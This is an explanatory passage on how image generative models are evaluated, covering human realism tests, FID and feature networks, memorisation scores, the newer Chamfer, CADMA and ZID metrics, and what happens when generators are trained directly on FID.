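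If half the images are real and people can't tell them from generated ones, the error rate is 50%. Someone who answers at random is also wrong 50% of the time, so careless answers make a model look better than it is. Participants also need to know what the real images look like. *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (Stein, Cresswell and colleagues, 2023) criticises another study for giving its participants no practice and no knowledge of the training data.

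Some tests compare groups of images instead. Yang and colleagues showed 17 people pairs of three-by-three grids from the same ImageNet class and collected 2,929 votes on which grid had the higher visual fidelity. People preferred the images that generators made after further training to those made before it. But they preferred real photographs to images from the best generator, even though the generator's images had the better FID. A grid gives people some idea of variety, but Stein and colleagues object that a single image can decide the vote on a whole set.

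### A test of 41 models

Stein and colleagues used the version of HYPE without a time limit to test 41 models trained on CIFAR-10, ImageNet, faces or bedrooms. They paid more than 1,000 participants and collected 207,000 answers, or about 5,000 per model. If the answers were independent, an error rate of 30% would have a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points with 5,000 answers, compared with 4.6 points with 100. Most of the models on each dataset differed enough for a clear ranking.

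Diffusion models had the highest human error rates on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and bedrooms, so people found their images the most realistic. On faces, they did about as well as GANs and transformers. GANs often had better FIDs, however. On ImageNet, for example, GigaGAN had a better FID than five of the six diffusion models, although images from diffusion models as a group were significantly more realistic than those from GANs. Outside CIFAR-10, no common score based on Inception features correlated strongly with the human error rate.

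FID also reflects diversity, so the GANs' better scores could have been justified if diffusion models produced less varied images. The researchers measured variety within each ImageNet class using the Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of different images in a set. Most diffusion models came much closer than GigaGAN to the variety of the training data, yet GigaGAN had a better FID, so greater diversity doesn't explain the GANs' advantage. The researchers also compared the error rate on each real image with a measure of its rarity, and found that people weren't simply mistaking unusual photographs for fakes.

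### What a change of feature network does

Stein and colleagues traced FID back to the pixels to find out which parts of an image affect it. Inception's features responded mostly to areas outside the face in face images and to a single object in bedroom images. DINOv2's features usually responded to the main objects and the overall structure.

The researchers then calculated the same Fréchet distance with other networks' features. Using DINOv2's features made the distance agree much better with people on all three high-resolution datasets. CLIP and MAE (a network trained to fill in hidden parts of images) also did much better than Inception. SwAV, which earlier work had proposed as a replacement, did relatively poorly. Replacing the Fréchet distance with a kernel distance hardly changed the rankings. The choice of features also mattered more than the choice of distance in the tests by Gallegati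 and colleagues.

The evidence for DINOv2 comes from only 8 to 13 generative models per dataset, and with eight models a correlation must exceed about 0.7 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers also compared nine feature networks on the same human answers and recommended the one that did best, which can make its advantage look larger than it would be on new models. The generative models they tested date from 2023 or earlier.

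Precision was a weaker guide to realism than the Fréchet distance. Even with features whose Fréchet distance matched human judgments, high precision didn't consistently coincide with a high human error rate.

### What a realism test misses

A model that produced the same perfect photograph every time would fool people half the time, despite having no variety. Stein and colleagues saw a milder version of this problem when they tested the diffusion model DiT at two strengths of guidance, a setting that makes images match their class more closely but reduces variety. Strong guidance raised the human error rate, so the images looked more real. It also raised FID from 2.80 to 17.24, and the images within a class became visibly more alike.

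Here FID detected a fault that the human test couldn't. The Fréchet distance on DINOv2 features was also better for the weaker guidance, though by a smaller margin, and the strongly guided model still scored very well. Stein and colleagues conclude that this score emphasises fidelity more than diversity. Choosing a score because it agrees with human judgements of single images may favour this emphasis, since those judgements don't measure diversity.

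### Finding copied images

A realism test can't detect copying either, since a stored training photograph is realistic. FID has the same weakness, as Gulrajani, Raffel and Metz showed with a memorised training set. *The Fault in Our Metrics*, a newer paper, reports that a random 10,000 of ImageNet's 1.2 million training photographs have an FID of 4.13, and 50,000 have an FID of 0.85. A program that stored those 50,000 photographs would score better than every model in the paper's benchmark except the four that used FID in training.

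Stein and colleagues tested three scores designed to detect copying. The first classifies a generated image as authentic if it is further from its nearest training image than that training image is from its own nearest training neighbour. The $C_T$ score tests whether generated images lie closer to the training images than test images do. The third score places a Gaussian on each generated image and counts how many of these Gaussians fit the training data too closely.

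To establish which models had copied training images, the researchers searched for copies directly. They compared 100,000 images from each model with the training set, using a pixel distance adjusted for how close each image is to other training images. Without this adjustment, a plain image could look like a copy just because it resembles many photographs. Most CIFAR-10 models had copied some images exactly. The dataset contains many duplicates, which makes copying more likely. On the other three datasets, they found no conclusive evidence of exact copies, but some ImageNet and bedroom models produced images with nearly the same content as a training image and different pixels. These made up less than 0.5% of DiT's output.

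All three scores responded to copying in an artificial test in which every image became a closer and closer reconstruction of a training image. They did much worse on the actual CIFAR-10 models. Only the $C_T$ score usually moved in the right direction as the share of copies rose.

The researchers then replaced the training images with test images. A model can't copy images it has never seen, so a score that detects copying should change. The authenticity and $C_T$ scores stayed almost the same, so something other than copying determined them, probably fidelity for the authenticity score and a loss of variety for $C_T$. The third score doesn't use the training set in a way that allows this check.

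Stein and colleagues recommend searching for copies directly and reporting what share of generated images are copies. This takes a lot of work because someone has to tune the threshold for counting an image as a copy. The search would also miss an image assembled from parts of several training photographs.

### Checks with a known answer

An easier way to test a score is to change a set of images in a known way and see whether the score responds as it should. Existing fidelity and diversity scores often failed the sanity checks that Räisä and colleagues ran in *Position*. Three proposals from 2026 address such failures.

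#### Chamfer distance

*The Fault in Our Metrics* begins with five real points at the corners of a regular pentagon, each 1 unit from the centre. The generated set has one point at the centre and five at the corners of a second pentagon, 12% larger and rotated so that its corners fall between those of the first. No real point coincides with a generated one. Precision, recall and coverage, computed with one nearest neighbour, are all 1 because the balls around the points are large enough to contain the other set. The two sets also have the same mean and covariance, so the Fréchet distance is 0.

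The paper proposes the Chamfer distance, which replaces the balls with the distances themselves. For real feature vectors $x_i$ and generated ones $y_j$, its two scores are

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}\min_i\|y_j-x_i\|, \qquad \text{coverage} = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min_j\|x_i-y_j\|$$

Lower scores are better for both fidelity and coverage. A generated image far from every real one raises the fidelity score, and a real image far from every generated one raises the coverage score. For the pentagons, fidelity is about 0.72 and coverage is about 0.66.

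Two random samples of the same photographs also lie some distance apart, so these values alone don't show that the two sets come from different distributions. On Inception features, two random sets of 10,000 ImageNet photographs had a fidelity of 10.59 and a coverage of 10.57. With 50,000 photographs in the set being scored, coverage improved to 9.56. Models are therefore comparable only if they are all scored with the same number of images.

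The paper also added noise to the compressed form of 5,000 photographs, which visibly damaged the images. Precision and recall stayed at or near 1, while the Chamfer fidelity rose steadily from 31.4 to 35.0. But every damaged image had its own original in the reference set, so it was likely to stay inside the ball around that original. A generator's flawed images have no such originals, so precision may detect their flaws better than this test suggests.

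The Chamfer distance separates some current models that have nearly equal FIDs. StyleGAN-XL and DiT have FIDs of 2.09 and 1.92, but Chamfer fidelities of 76.2 and 58.0. Much of this separation probably comes from the benchmark's DINOv2 features, because the Fréchet distance on those features also separates the two models, at 318 and 109. Priming-L, a one-step model, does better than DiT on this Fréchet distance but worse on both Chamfer scores. The paper has no human study to show which ranking is right.

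Coverage also changes little when the class proportions are wrong. When a tenth of the ImageNet classes made up half of the images instead of a tenth, coverage worsened only from 10.09 to 10.26, while FID rose from 0.76 to 7.72. The benchmark takes its reference images from the training set, so copying training images would improve a model's scores.

The Chamfer distance may also give better scores to averaged images than to real ones, as the batch Wasserstein distance does. This advantage shrinks as the search for the nearest point covers more points, but it shrinks slowly in high dimensions.

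#### CADMA

The matching score from *CADMA*, which pairs each real image with at most one generated image, handles wrong proportions better. In one test, the researchers removed images from some CIFAR-10 classes and added images from the others. They knew the correct coverage at every stage, and the matching score's average error was 0.039, compared with 0.239 for ordinary coverage. When they added outliers instead, the errors were 0.025 and 0.189. Across these tests and two on artificial data, the matching score's average error was 0.027, only slightly better than the 0.035 of clipped coverage, an existing score.

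*CADMA* also scores mode dropping and mode collapse separately. It measures mode dropping as ordinary coverage minus the matching score, and mode collapse as the share of generated images that lie near real ones but have no partner.

The mode-dropping score has a misleading name, because it can fall to 0 when the generator drops a mode completely. In the earlier example, with one generated sample at 1 and five at 11, coverage is 1 and the matching score is 0.67, so the mode-dropping score is 0.33. If the generator puts all six samples at 11, the first group of real points has no samples near it. Coverage and the matching score are then both 0.5, so the mode-dropping score is 0. The dropped mode lowers the matching score instead, from 0.67 to 0.5.

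The method needs equal numbers of real and generated images and doesn't measure fidelity. It also uses 70 neighbours, far more than the 3 typical for recall.

#### ZID

*What FID Hides* (Chen, 2026) shows with actual images that FID can rate noise above photographs. Chen started with 512 images of random noise and changed their pixels until the mean and covariance of their Inception features matched those of 512 ImageNet photographs. The results still looked like noise, but their FID was 24.7, compared with 58.6 for 512 new photographs. Both values are high because the sets are small. The noise scored better because Chen had fitted it to the accidental properties of the original 512 photographs. The Kernel Inception Distance (KID) didn't detect the noise either.

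Using more images doesn't fix the underlying problem, which is that FID compares only the means and covariances of features. Chen also constructed a set of artificial features that form two clusters but have the same mean and covariance as real CIFAR-10 features. With 25,000 samples, the artificial features had an FID of 2.00, compared with 1.99 for real features.

Chen's alternative, ZID, works as follows.

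1. Put the real and generated feature vectors in one pool and measure how similar each pair is, in three different ways.
2. For each way, add up the similarities within the real set and within the generated set.
3. Combine the two sums into one number that shows whether both sets are more alike internally than chance would make them, and another that shows which set is more tightly packed.
4. Compare these six numbers with what random labels would give, and combine them into one score.
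5. Shuffle the labels "real" and "generated" many times and recalculate the score, to see how often chance produces one as high.

The noise images scored 17.2, higher than all 499 random shuffles. New photographs scored 0.86, and about a third of the shuffles scored at least as high.

ZID can also show whether a model's images are too similar or too scattered. FID, KID and ZID were all lowest at the second of four guidance strengths tested on DiT. FID and KID can't show how the settings on either side of it differ, but ZID showed that the images were too scattered at the weakest guidance and too similar at the other three.

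In tests on CIFAR-10 features with 200 samples per set, ZID detected each of eight kinds of change at least 70% of the time, while every other established score in the comparison almost completely missed at least one. But FID was better at detecting that two of the ten CIFAR-10 classes were missing, which it did 93% of the time compared with 85% for ZID. ZID scores are comparable only at the same sample size, and its three measures of similarity sometimes give conflicting results about whether images are too similar or too scattered, as they did for the noise images. These tests measure sensitivity to any difference in features, including differences that people might not care about.

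ZID isn't a test for copying. A generator that returned random training photographs would produce a fresh sample of real data, which ZID should accept if the reference set contains other photographs.

### When a score becomes the target

Chen's noise images are an extreme result of optimising a score. Yang and colleagues got less extreme results when they trained generators on FID. In a stress test, they used 100 times the usual learning rate and also optimised the Inception Score. Their small generator's FID improved from 3.31 to 2.09, and its Inception Score rose from 255 to 660, compared with 232 for real photographs. But the images had unnatural colours and obvious artefacts, and the average distance ratio across six feature spaces, which is 1 for real photographs, worsened from 13.7 to 50.7.

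It can also happen by accident. To estimate FID during training, the researchers stored the features of recently generated images. With 50,000 stored images, FID and the average ratio both improved. With 500,000, many of the features came from outdated versions of the generator. FID still improved, from 3.31 to 1.22, but the ratio worsened from 13.7 to 17.7.

*The Fault in Our Metrics* independently evaluated two of Yang's larger generators, with the results below. Lower is better in every column. The last three columns use DINOv2 features, which were not used in training.

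| | FID | Fréchet distance on DINOv2 | Chamfer fidelity | Chamfer coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JiT-H | 1.65 | 79.9 | 56.6 | 52.7 |
| JiT-H, trained on FID | 0.39 | 124.2 | 61.7 | 54.5 |
| JiT-H, trained on three feature spaces | 0.43 | 51.9 | 52.8 | 52.5 |
| pMF-H | 1.97 | 111.2 | 59.9 | 53.8 |
| pMF-H, trained on FID | 0.39 | 68.4 | 57.5 | 52.9 |

For JiT-H, training on FID alone cut FID by three quarters, but all three other measures got worse. Those three measures share one feature network, so they aren't independent of each other, but Yang's own average ratio also worsened, from 7.7 to 10.2. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the training method, because the original JiT-H runs its network 99 times per image and the trained version runs it once. A smaller JiT run in one step had an FID of 292 before this training, so the training did teach it to produce images.

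For pMF-H, which needs only one step both before and after optimising FID, every measure improved. Optimising FID can therefore produce real progress, but FID doesn't show whether the progress is real. Even the version of JiT-H trained on three feature spaces may have a flaw, because its recall on DINOv2 features fell from 0.40 to 0.29, although its Chamfer coverage improved slightly.

A GAN generator also trains on a score from its critic, but the critic keeps learning. If the critic's slope stayed at −1 in the earlier one-dimensional example, the generator could keep moving past the data while the critic value kept falling. Training the critic further reverses its slope, which pushes the generator back.

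FID can't fall below 0, so a generator can't keep lowering it indefinitely in this way. But Inception's features are fixed, so if they miss a flaw, training on FID won't push the generator to fix it. A critic can learn to detect new flaws, but then its values from different times are no longer on the same scale. Fixed features keep FID comparable across models and years, which is useful for evaluation but makes FID easier to exploit in training. Whichever score guides the training, an independent check needs a critic or feature network that the generator hasn't trained against.

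### Judging images by their use

When generated images serve as training data for other models, it matters little whether they fool people. In 2019, Ravuri and Vinyals proposed the classification accuracy score to test how well images serve this purpose. They trained an image classifier only on generated ImageNet pictures and measured its accuracy on real photographs. When trained on pictures from BigGAN-deep, then a leading GAN, the classifier was right about 43% of the time, compared with 73% for the same classifier trained on real photographs. Pictures from VQ-VAE-2, a type of autoencoder, gave about 55%, although its FID was worse than BigGAN-deep's. Neither FID nor the Inception Score predicted these accuracies well.

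Unlike human ratings of single images, the test is sensitive to diversity. If a generator produces only one breed within a type of dog, or only front views, the classifier will do badly on photographs of other breeds or angles. Accuracy for each class also shows which classes the generator fails on.

However, a stored copy of the training set would match the real data's 73%, so the test must be paired with a separate search for copies. It also requires labelled classes and may barely penalise artefacts that don't affect recognition. Stein and colleagues caution that the model with the best Fréchet distance on DINOv2 features may not be the most useful for training classifiers. They also leave open whether their recommendations apply to medical or astronomical images.
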